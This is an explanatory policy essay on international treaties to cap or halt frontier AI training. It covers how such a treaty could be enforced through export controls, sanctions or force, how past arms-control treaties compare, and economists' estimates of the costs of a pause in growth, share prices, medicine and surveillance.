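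The promised exchange may have taken place quietly around the Shenzhen meeting, or it may have been delayed. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. There seems to be no public record of a separate session, a shared test or a working alert channel. Another chance comes in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

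The military pledge covers how armed forces use AI, so a country could honor it and still train a model of any size. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Still, Scher and colleagues did not expect the United States and China to begin with a cap, and the incident channel resembles one of the early steps they described. If the governments use the channel to report real incidents honestly, each will learn something about how candid the other is before having to trust it on anything larger.

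### Voters and legislatures

The public is much more supportive of a limit than either president, judging by the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which 64% supported the superintelligence statement. But agreeing with such a statement in a survey is easier than accepting slower growth or a military strike on a foreign data center would be.

Few legislators have gone as far as the campaigners. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the most advanced models to go through a federal testing program before release. By the end of that year, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI statement asking for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Neither proposal includes a cap on training compute.

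The American constitution also makes a treaty difficult, because only the president can negotiate one and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. The Republican losses in November's midterm elections may make domestic rules more likely, but Trump can veto a bill and can decline to negotiate with China until his term ends in January 2029. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two countries reach their agreement that year. A president could change course suddenly after an accident, which is one way MIRI imagines a halt beginning.

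### Incentives, export controls and sanctions

The mildest way to enforce a limit is to give countries a reason to join. The MIRI draft would generally ban sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. That would be a strong incentive for most countries, which have no advanced chip industry and do no frontier training, so they would lose little by agreeing to the limit. The 2023 treaty draft's vague promise to share AI's benefits would probably add little further incentive.

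Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a license, because China is building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, withholding chips would still hurt China, but less each year.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and it tightened the rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new restrictions also cover data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese customers. A treaty would need a similar rule, since a country without chips can train a model on another country's. But the current controls exist to keep America ahead, and China would probably want Washington to relax them in return for accepting a cap. That would put more advanced chips in China, where American inspectors would have to keep track of them.

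The MIRI draft treaty gives a member accused of breaking the rules only days to answer a complaint. But the governing council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Sanctions on either would have to come from the other country and its allies, outside the council.

Sanctions are also slow. They may persuade a government that wants trade more than it wants superintelligence, but a government that expects superintelligence to make it the world's strongest power will expect to outlast them. Sanctions alone would therefore be unlikely to reduce the payoff from cheating from 90 to 30, as in the example above, and the other countries would have to stop the project.

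A low cap is harder to verify than a high one, but it gives other countries more time to respond to a violation. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, but would need about nine more months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of recent frontier runs. If other countries discovered the site early, they could use those months for negotiation and sanctions. With 100,000 chips, they would have only about a month. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave no such margin, because a project that crossed it would already be larger than nearly any known today.

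### Force and the risk of war

The MIRI draft's last resort is an attack on the offending project. Yudkowsky thought governments should announce this threat in advance. If everyone believes the threat, nobody has to carry it out, and it makes the treaty safer.

A threat to enforce the limit with air strikes is hard to believe when the violator has nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States and Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before its first test, and decided against it. Once China had the bomb, an attack became far more dangerous. Air strikes also tend to delay a nuclear program rather than end it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*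 (Ng, 2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting, more than a year after the 2025 strikes, Trump was still telling Xi that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon".

A government deciding whether to strike would have to weigh the chance of starting a war against the chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose it is 50% sure that a suspected site is real, and thinks a real project would have a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. If the strike would certainly succeed, the expected number of lives saved is

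0.5 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 400 million.

If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, the strike can be expected to save more lives than it takes if its chance of causing such a war is below 20%. If the project has only a 1% chance of causing extinction, that limit falls to 2%. These numbers are invented, but force seems to make sense only when a government has both good intelligence and a high estimate of the danger. The accused country might well believe its project was safe and see the strike as an unprovoked attack.

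Sabotage is less likely to start a war than an air strike, but developers can often recover from it within weeks. Attacking the power supply or the chips would cause longer delays than damaging a training run, but it might also look more like an act of war.

### Leaving the agreement

A country could also avoid punishment for cheating by openly withdrawing from the treaty. Negotiators with Iran used the idea of "breakout time", the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb if it stopped complying. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. For AI, the equivalent is the time a country would need to train a forbidden model with the chips it already has.

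A country with a million H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. It would also need time to connect the chips and catch up on research, so months are more realistic than days.

Under the 2023 treaty draft, the main protection if a country withdrew would be its six months' notice. The MIRI draft would also make a departing country surrender its large clusters, but these would be on its own territory, guarded by its own police. If it refused to hand them over, the other members would again have to decide whether to use force.

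Governments could lengthen breakout time by spreading chips over several countries, connecting them only by slow links, or limiting their number. Each measure would make legal uses of AI more expensive. The MIRI draft's research ban would also lengthen breakout time, because a country that had stopped studying better methods would need time to rebuild its teams.

### What arms control can and cannot teach

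The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an encouraging precedent because the leading powers limited themselves. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and limited each new one to 35,000 tons. The limits on battleships largely held for more than a decade.

The treaty limited the size of heavy cruisers but not their number, and navies then put their effort into building them. AI developers could similarly shift their effort to reinforcement learning or inference if a rule limited only pre-training. Japan had accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. It resented this ratio and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A cap that left China permanently behind would create the same risk of resentment and withdrawal.

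The comparison with naval treaties fails on timing, because rivals might have less than a year to respond after a country withdrew from an AI treaty. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. It began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit, in 1937 and finished it at the end of 1941, so its rivals had seven years to respond.

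The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest match to a compute cap, since it set a single numerical limit on the size of nuclear test explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, but verification problems delayed its entry into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. Both said they would respect the limit in the meantime, but American officials repeatedly accused the Soviets of breaking it.

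Other countries can detect a nuclear test from the shaking it causes, but a training run may leave no sign outside the building. The treaty also required much less than a halt to AI development would, since both sides kept their arsenals and continued to design new warheads using smaller tests. Its success is evidence that rivals can accept a high limit, but weaker evidence that they would agree to stop below the frontier.

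The drafts borrow most from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. That treaty offers countries peaceful nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons, and it relies on inspectors from an international agency. It also depends on controlling scarce materials, much as a compute cap depends on controlling chips. Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s.

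The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, whereas an AI halt would have to restrain the United States and China first. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, and sanctions did not stop its weapons program. The world has lived with that failure because one more country with a few bombs does not end civilization. If supporters of a halt are right about superintelligence, an AI treaty would have to prevent every failure of this kind.

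A superpower has also broken a treaty in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran a biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections. Western governments suspected a violation, especially after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the scale of the program only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. If an AI treaty relied on whistleblowers to expose a large Chinese or American project, exposure could take just as long.

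## What would a cap or halt cost?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement, people would go without useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. They also acknowledge that inspections might expose secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers over computing. They don't quantify any of these losses or risks. Aguirre doesn't estimate how many cures his plan would delay, and none of the treaty drafts includes a dollar estimate. The available estimates come mostly from economists, an investor and a philosopher, who were often answering a slightly different question.

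### Investment and share prices

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, Fortune reported in October. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. By late October, these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Bloomberg's count, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

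The $3 trillion is not an estimate of what a cap would cost. Money already spent is gone with or without a cap, so the loss on existing chips and buildings is the fall in what they can earn. Companies would have to honor signed contracts or pay to get out of them. They could redirect money they had planned to spend but not yet committed, and society would lose only the extra benefit AI would have brought over the alternative.

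How much existing chips could still earn depends on whether their owners can switch them from training to inference, which most of the drafts allow. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier company's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. A halt would free much of that compute. Anthropic has told investors that it treats its compute as a single pool and that demand has usually exceeded supply. Customers would therefore probably use a lot of the freed capacity, though at lower prices. Anthropic has also warned that some of its infrastructure could be unsuitable if its needs changed.

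Investors could lose a lot of money without a treaty, too. *After the AI Crash* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years. The bank's analysts think the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify that spending, while consultants at Bain put the figure at $2 trillion. If revenue was going to fall short anyway, some of the losses people blame on a halt would have happened without one.

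Companies may also be building more than is good for everyone else. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an illustrative model in which people are best off with about 86% of the AI capacity a competitive market would install, because the lower risk and the savings on equipment outweigh the lost production. Deeper cuts make them worse off. In a version with two industries, more capacity can be better than less.

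The most detailed estimate of stock market losses is Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by a private investor worried about his own shares. He imagines an international agency that limits AI to roughly the level of the best 2026 models for two years, starting in 2028. In this scenario, progress slows by a factor of five and spending on training falls by 90%, but cheaper chips encourage people to run existing models more.

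| Companies | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier AI laboratories | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 28% | 18% |

The length of the pause makes little difference to the market's immediate fall, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. Investors care more about the rules they expect afterward. The market falls by 24.5% if those rules allow 75% of the progress that would happen without regulation, and by 30.3% if they allow only 30%. AI revenue drops only slightly, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, and then starts growing again.

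These results depend heavily on how much investors expect from AI. In the model, without a pause, economic growth would reach 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue would pass $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces today. If investors expected less, the losses would be smaller. The model also leaves out any gain from avoiding a catastrophe, after which the shares would be worth nothing. Share prices reflect expected future profits, so adding these losses to the lost growth discussed next would be double counting.

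### Slower economic growth

Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected growth to stay close to existing trends, partly because they thought AI's productivity gains would spread slowly and unevenly. When asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted American growth of 3.5% a year, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). If a ten-year halt kept annual growth at 2.4% instead of 3.5%, the economy would end up about 10% smaller.

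Other models imply much larger losses. The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can work alone and copy themselves. This is close to the choice Aguirre wants governments to make. With agents, growth is on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher. The median difference is 2.6 points, because a few simulations with enormous growth raise the average. By 2045 the economy with agents is 3.6 times as large as the one without. Losing 3.8 points of growth a year for ten years would leave the economy about 31% smaller.

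Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which the world economy grows 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks. After ten years, an economy growing 2.4% a year would be 59% smaller than one growing 12%.

All these figures overstate the cost of a halt in one way, because they count AI's entire contribution to growth as lost. Businesses could still get much more out of existing models, and some of the lost growth might come back if companies caught up quickly after the halt. Sytsma assumes that alignment has been solved, so those figures measure the cost of a limit in a world that would not need one to guard against misaligned AI.

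GDP is also a poor measure of who loses. In the rapid scenario, the surveyed economists expected about 10 million fewer American jobs by 2050, with the richest tenth of the population holding 80% of the wealth. A worker who would have lost a job to AI might be better off under a halt even if the country were poorer.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares growth and extinction directly. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

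growth rate ÷ yearly risk = value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The right side starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they become willing to give up more consumption for another year of life. How fast it rises depends on how much they enjoy the extra money.

With "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich someone already is. The right side then takes 40 years to reach 10. By then, consumption has risen about 50-fold, and the chance that everyone has died is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Jones's institute at Stanford, quotes him as surprised that people with these preferences would accept such a gamble.

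Most people probably value extra consumption less as they get richer. If we repeat the calculation with a risk aversion of 2, a common assumption under which that value falls quickly, people stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. But if AI also improves medicine so that people live longer, Jones finds that they should again accept fairly large risks, even when they care little about extra consumption, because they gain years of life, which is also what extinction would take away.

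In the basic model, there is no growth without AI, and waiting does not make AI safer. Adding either growth without AI or safety gains from waiting would favor stopping sooner. But the model suggests that delayed medicine is a stronger objection to a halt than delayed wealth, at least in countries that are already rich.

In a second paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average person consumes in a year. With cautious figures for the other two terms,

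safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

= 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that increasing spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Jones's full model has more optimistic assumptions about effectiveness and recommends spending much more:

| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 1% risk over ten years, half of it removable | 15.8% |
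| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% |
| Spending much less effective | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts as well as people alive now | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. This happens when the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. For example, assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% is enough to bring the best amount to zero, and so is assuming that the spending is a fifth as effective. When Jones counted a future generation the size of today's population, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 15%.

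*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that a government acting in everyone's interest should pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk.

Neither paper evaluates a halt, but a halt would also give up output to reduce risk. In Jones's first scenario, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By that standard, a ten-year halt that cost the same and cut the risk by more than a third of a percentage point would be better value.

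Sytsma calculates that it would take other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to offset the loss of AI agents until 2045. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $100,000 to an American, or about 1.2 times GDP per person. Confining AI to tools would therefore be worth the cost if it lowered the risk by about 1 to 2.4 percentage points. The case for the limit would be stronger if this comparison included future people, and weaker if it included any lives the agents would have saved.

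### Delayed medicine

Bostrom gets the 1,400 years of life in the heart surgery comparison by supposing that superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year (1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400). With so much to gain, a long delay is rarely worthwhile, but several changes to the assumptions favor waiting longer:

- **Discounting the future.** If people care 3% less about each successive year, the distant centuries of a very long life count for little, so they should take more care with the years they already have. But if life with superintelligence would also be much better, impatience becomes a reason to hurry.
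- **Caution about one's own life.** Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom's best delays get longer when the model includes this reluctance.
- **Medical progress from other sources.** If people became confident that treatments would slow aging by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a smaller risk of death than waiting 10 years involves now.
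- **Future generations.** Bostrom leaves them out, and has said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

Medical progress matters a lot for treaty design. A halt that lets researchers keep building narrow medical AI, as the MIRI draft is meant to do, would lead to fewer deaths than one that stops all large training runs. It would also make the wait easier to bear.

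Bostrom would also pause later, just after developers build AGI, because he expects safety research to go fastest when they can study the actual system before releasing it widely. He advises getting there quickly and then waiting for a few months or years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A compute cap would make everyone wait earlier, when safety progress is slower, so under Bostrom's assumptions more people would die for each unit of safety gained. MIRI would answer that a system worth studying this way might already be too dangerous to have in a laboratory.

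The old and the sick have more to lose from a delay than the young and healthy. But not all older people see it that way. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. He mentions that he is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65.

No one has credibly estimated how many more people would die under a particular cap. Nobody knows which treatments researchers could discover with a model trained on 10²⁷ FLOP but not with one trained on 10²⁴. Clinical trials would take years in either case, so most of the additional deaths would come long after the cap took effect, when doctors would otherwise have had the new treatments.

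### The growth that Plan A allows

The AI Futures Project expects Plan A to bring faster growth than any country has ever had, even though the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. American output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by Bayesian Investor. Seven years at 80% would multiply output about 61 times. Under the plan, governments limit robots and chips to fourfold growth a year, and companies pay around $200,000 for a permit to add a robot. In 2032 each American gets a dividend of $45,000, more than half of today's GDP per person.

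In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds that only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37. He expects people to have more than enough to live on, but finds the social effects hard to predict.

If these projections are right, MIRI's halt would be far more expensive than Plan A. But they depend on AI matching the top human experts by the mid-2030s, and on tens of millions of robots that can build factories and more robots. Bayesian Investor thinks annual growth of 30% to 60% is more likely, which would still multiply output by between 6 and 27 over seven years. The economists in the survey predicted 3.5% even when told to assume extremely rapid progress in AI. Forecasts this far apart reflect a disagreement about how the whole economy works, and nobody has evidence from a comparable case.

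Kokotajlo also thinks AI frozen at today's level would still transform the economy over 20 years, about as much as the internet did. If he is right, a halt would not mean economic stagnation. Plan A would create wealth but is also risky, since Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

The MIRI draft would give officials wide powers to monitor chips, training runs and AI researchers. Scher and colleagues point out that the American government already watches many people, including its own citizens, and that it restricts exports, inspects nuclear plants and stops people from publishing some nuclear research. They suggest giving the new agencies narrow powers, having several countries supervise them, and making their work as public as possible. These precedents make the plan more believable, but governments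 have abused some of these powers.

Their main reply is that racing would give far more power to the few people who controlled the first aligned superintelligence. This is a strong reply to someone who expects companies to solve alignment, but it matters less to someone who shares MIRI's view that a superintelligence built soon would probably obey nobody. They also compare a halt only with an unrestricted race. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, or a limit on how much compute companies spend on new capabilities, would restrain the most powerful developers while putting far fewer people under surveillance than a halt would.

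A strict halt might need even more monitoring than the MIRI draft describes. The AI Futures Project imagines that under Plan S, AI research would become as taboo as human cloning and progress would be at least ten times slower. Bayesian Investor doubts that a taboo would be enough and expects such a slowdown to need "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". Human cloning is easier to recognize than a computer science method that might one day help build superintelligence.

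A halt would do little about the surveillance that is already possible. The MIRI draft does not restrict how governments use existing models, which they could use to read messages or follow people on camera. The treaty would keep governments from getting better surveillance tools, but it would also give them more reasons to watch people. There is no credible estimate of how likely these powers would be to turn a democracy into a dictatorship, or of how that risk compares with the risk under an AI race.

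### The cost of checking

The equipment for inspecting declared data centers looks cheap. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and says it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. Even if the four companies spent all $740 billion of their 2026 capital budgets on data centers, the added cost would be $0.7 billion to $7.4 billion a year.

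Governments would have to pay inspectors and informants, search for hidden chips, and move thousands of small clusters to approved sites. Companies would lose computing time whenever inspectors reran their work or made them turn chips off, and if an algorithm leaked, they could lose more than the value of all the inspection equipment. Nobody has published a credible total for these costs, and a war over enforcement would cost far more.

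Plan A's threat to destroy data centers if the deal collapsed would add to the expense of building them. Kokotajlo suggests putting some of the new ones in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. Investors would presumably want a high return for funding data centers that might be destroyed.

### Ceilings, delays and existing models

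A short delay could require fairly little sacrifice because computing power grows quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats the best experts at nearly everything. In the model, a company first spends all its compute on safety research and then follows its original development path. If its compute quadruples every year, a company that starts that path a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for capabilities instead of half, and can use the rest for safety.

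If safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to work, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. But they would get nothing for the first two years. If the research is more productive, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1%. These figures are only illustrations, because Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. They do show that a modest delay can take little value from customers over five years and still be very unpopular at the start.

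Gan's other paper finds that a company can considerably reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying its models. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, mostly near the beginning, the extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%.

| Rule | Existing models | What people would lose | Estimate |
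|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about a year's delay for safety research | Legal, but companies may use their chips for safety instead | Some AI services | 4.1% to 13% of five years' services in Gan's scenario |
| Two-year pause near the 2026 frontier | Legal | Better models for a few years, and possibly slower progress afterward | A 28% fall in share prices |
| Ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP | Legal | Little at first, since most recent models used less, but more once companies need larger runs | None |
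| MIRI's halt at 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal | Most improvements in general AI, possibly for decades | None |
| 2023 treaty draft at 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal above the cap | The same improvements, plus most of the AI that people use now | None |

The immediate cost depends most on how a treaty treats existing models. In Bayesian Investor's model, AI revenue is $570 billion in 2026, and the 2023 treaty draft would threaten much of that as soon as it took effect. MIRI's halt would let companies keep most of this revenue, but the improvements they had to forgo would accumulate each year.

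The cost of a halt also depends on when it begins. The forum essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, before most of its benefits had arrived. It argues that once AI does most of the innovating, stopping AI will be almost the same as stopping economic growth. If so, a halt will sacrifice more growth the longer governments wait to begin it. But a year's delay now would also postpone that later growth by a year, so the long-run loss can be large even if hardly anyone notices it at first.
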